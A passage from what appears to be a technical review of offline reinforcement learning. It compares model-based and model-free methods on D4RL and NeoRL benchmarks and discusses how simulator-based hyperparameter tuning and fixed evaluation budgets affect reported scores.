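CQL beats MOPO by nearly 28 points here, and both scores come from the same team's runs for *NeoRL* (2021). In that paper's statistical tests across a wider set of tasks, only CQL was significantly better than behavioural cloning, and MOPO was significantly worse. MOPO did win clearly on HalfCheetah's low and medium data.

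But these results are for MOPO before any retuning, and *NeoRL* warns that the method is sensitive to the rollout horizon and the penalty coefficient. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) suggests there was room for improvement. It combined MOPO with COCOA, an add-on that transforms the inputs of the policy and Q-function to keep them closer to familiar ones. The score rose from 1.0 to 61.7 on Hopper's medium data but fell from 65.9 to 42.4 on HalfCheetah's high data. The baseline scores come from the NeoRL paper, so new code and settings may account for part of the gains.

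VIPO leads CQL by 16 to 19 points at all three levels, which is good evidence that a model-based method can do well on narrow data. It is weaker evidence that model-based methods beat model-free ones in general, because CQL and EDAC date from 2020 and 2021. The table omits ReBRAC, a 2023 refinement of TD3+BC that sets separate imitation penalties for the actor and the critic. On the Adroit hand tasks, where Ni and colleagues include it, ReBRAC has the highest average.

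D4RL also has purely expert datasets, which most model-based papers omit. In the rerun by Jackson and colleagues, the averages over the three robots were:

| Method | Expert data |
|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 109.0 |
| TD3+BC | 105.9 |
| IQL | 104.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 103.7 |
| COMBO | 41.5 |
| MOPO | 40.1 |
| EDAC | 28.7 |
| CQL | 2.4 |

All the methods near the top imitate logged actions in some way. CQL and EDAC did worse than MOPO and COMBO, even though they use no dynamics model. On this narrowest kind of data, whether a method imitates seems to matter more than whether it has a model. Rigter and colleagues make a similar point about medium-expert data, where imitating the best 10% of logged runs can beat offline reinforcement learning.

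### Scores that depend on the simulator

Nearly all of these scores use settings that researchers chose by running the policies in the simulator. Ni and colleagues tried up to 15 combinations of two settings for each D4RL locomotion dataset and reported the best. Rigter and colleagues tried three combinations.

Trying more settings tends to raise a method's best score, even if the method is no better than another. Suppose two methods' scores across settings both follow a Gaussian with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of three settings then scores 68.5 on average, and the best of 15 scores 77.4. That 9-point difference is larger than the gap between VIPO and EDAC. A standard deviation of 10 is modest, since the choice of β alone changed one of COMBO's scores by 80 points.

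Some comparisons are missing because tuned settings are not available. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* left COMBO and RAMBO out of its NeoRL results because no published scores existed and finding suitable settings would have taken too much computing time.

Model-based methods usually have another advantage in Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends when the robot falls. Most of them take the exact rule for what counts as a fall from the simulator instead of learning it. A model can still mispredict the robot's posture, and so be wrong about whether it falls, but the rule correctly classifies whatever posture the model predicts. Jackson and colleagues kept this convention so that their scores would be comparable, but call it unrealistic. The model-free methods CQL and EDAC have only the endings recorded in the dataset.

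COMBO's rule for choosing β from the logged data alone did well in a small test, and Rigter and colleagues tested a similar rule for RAMBO, based on the size and stability of the Q-values during training. They used the rule to choose among their three configurations and then retrained with five seeds. Over 11 of the 12 datasets, the average score fell only from 68.9 to 65.7, although the score on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data fell by 14 points. The result is encouraging, but both rules were used to choose from short lists that their designers had drawn up for these benchmarks. One of RAMBO's three configurations even turns the adversary off, because this had worked well on some datasets.

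### A fixed budget for tuning

Jackson and colleagues propose measuring how a method's score depends on the number of test episodes it gets. Each method has one range of settings for all datasets, and the evaluation has four steps:

1. Draw settings at random from the range and train 20 policies.
2. Pick eight of the policies at random.
3. Run one episode at a time. A bandit algorithm decides which policy to try next, favouring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
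4. After each episode, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.

They average the results over five hundred repetitions of steps 2 to 4. Earlier papers typically report the score this curve approaches with unlimited testing, whereas an engineer with a real robot might be able to run only ten episodes.

Testing more policies does not always lead to a better choice. Suppose a reliable policy always scores 80, and an erratic one scores 100 half the time and 20 otherwise, for an average of 60. After one episode each, the erratic policy looks better half the time. With three erratic policies, at least one looks better than the reliable policy 88% of the time. Jackson and colleagues found such "distractor policies" among ReBRAC's policies on Hopper's medium data, and the selected policy got worse for a while as the bandit tried more policies.

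Jackson and colleagues ran the evaluation on nine datasets, only three of which were locomotion. No method was consistently best. ReBRAC led at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. On the six other datasets, which cover a robot hand, a kitchen and two kinds of maze, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth out of ten and never beat behavioural cloning at any budget. Jackson and colleagues also mention that Vladislav Kurenkov and Sergey Kolesnikov found in 2022 that behavioural cloning was the best choice when few test episodes were available.

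This is the most damaging result for the early model-based methods. However, the ranges of settings come from the original papers, which tested these three methods on little besides running robots. The result therefore shows new users that the published recipes do not transfer to other tasks, but it doesn't show that a dynamics model is useless for those tasks.

In a further experiment, Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's dynamics model but trained the policy on its rollouts with ReBRAC instead of SAC. The combination, MoBRAC, beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the remaining three. Much of the apparent gap between model-based and model-free methods may therefore come from the older algorithms that model-based methods use to train their policies.

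### MOPO, COMBO and CQL side by side

The guarantees in this table hold only under the listed conditions, which none of the three methods meets in practice with neural networks.

| | MOPO | COMBO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it penalises** | imagined reward, in proportion to the largest standard deviation that any network predicts | Q-values of state-action pairs that are more common in rollouts than in the log | Q-values of actions, in logged states, that the behaviour policy rarely took |
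| **What someone must tune** | λ and the rollout horizon | β, the share of real data $f$, the rollout policy and the horizon | β, or a target for the gap between the two average Q-values |
| **What the theory guarantees** | the penalised return is at most the true return, if the uncertainty estimate is never below the model's error | the value averaged over starting states is at most the true one, for a table of values and a large enough β | the value of every logged state is at most the true one, for a table of values, a large enough β and a log that contains every action |
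| **Where it does well** | varied data, HalfCheetah, and most of D4RL locomotion after retuning | tasks that differ from the logged one, and narrow D4RL data in its own paper | NeoRL's narrow data and the small AntMaze mazes |
| **Where it does badly** | NeoRL with its early settings, and tasks other than locomotion | Hopper in the single-codebase rerun, the larger mazes, and other tasks besides locomotion | random data, the jumping task, and expert data in the rerun |
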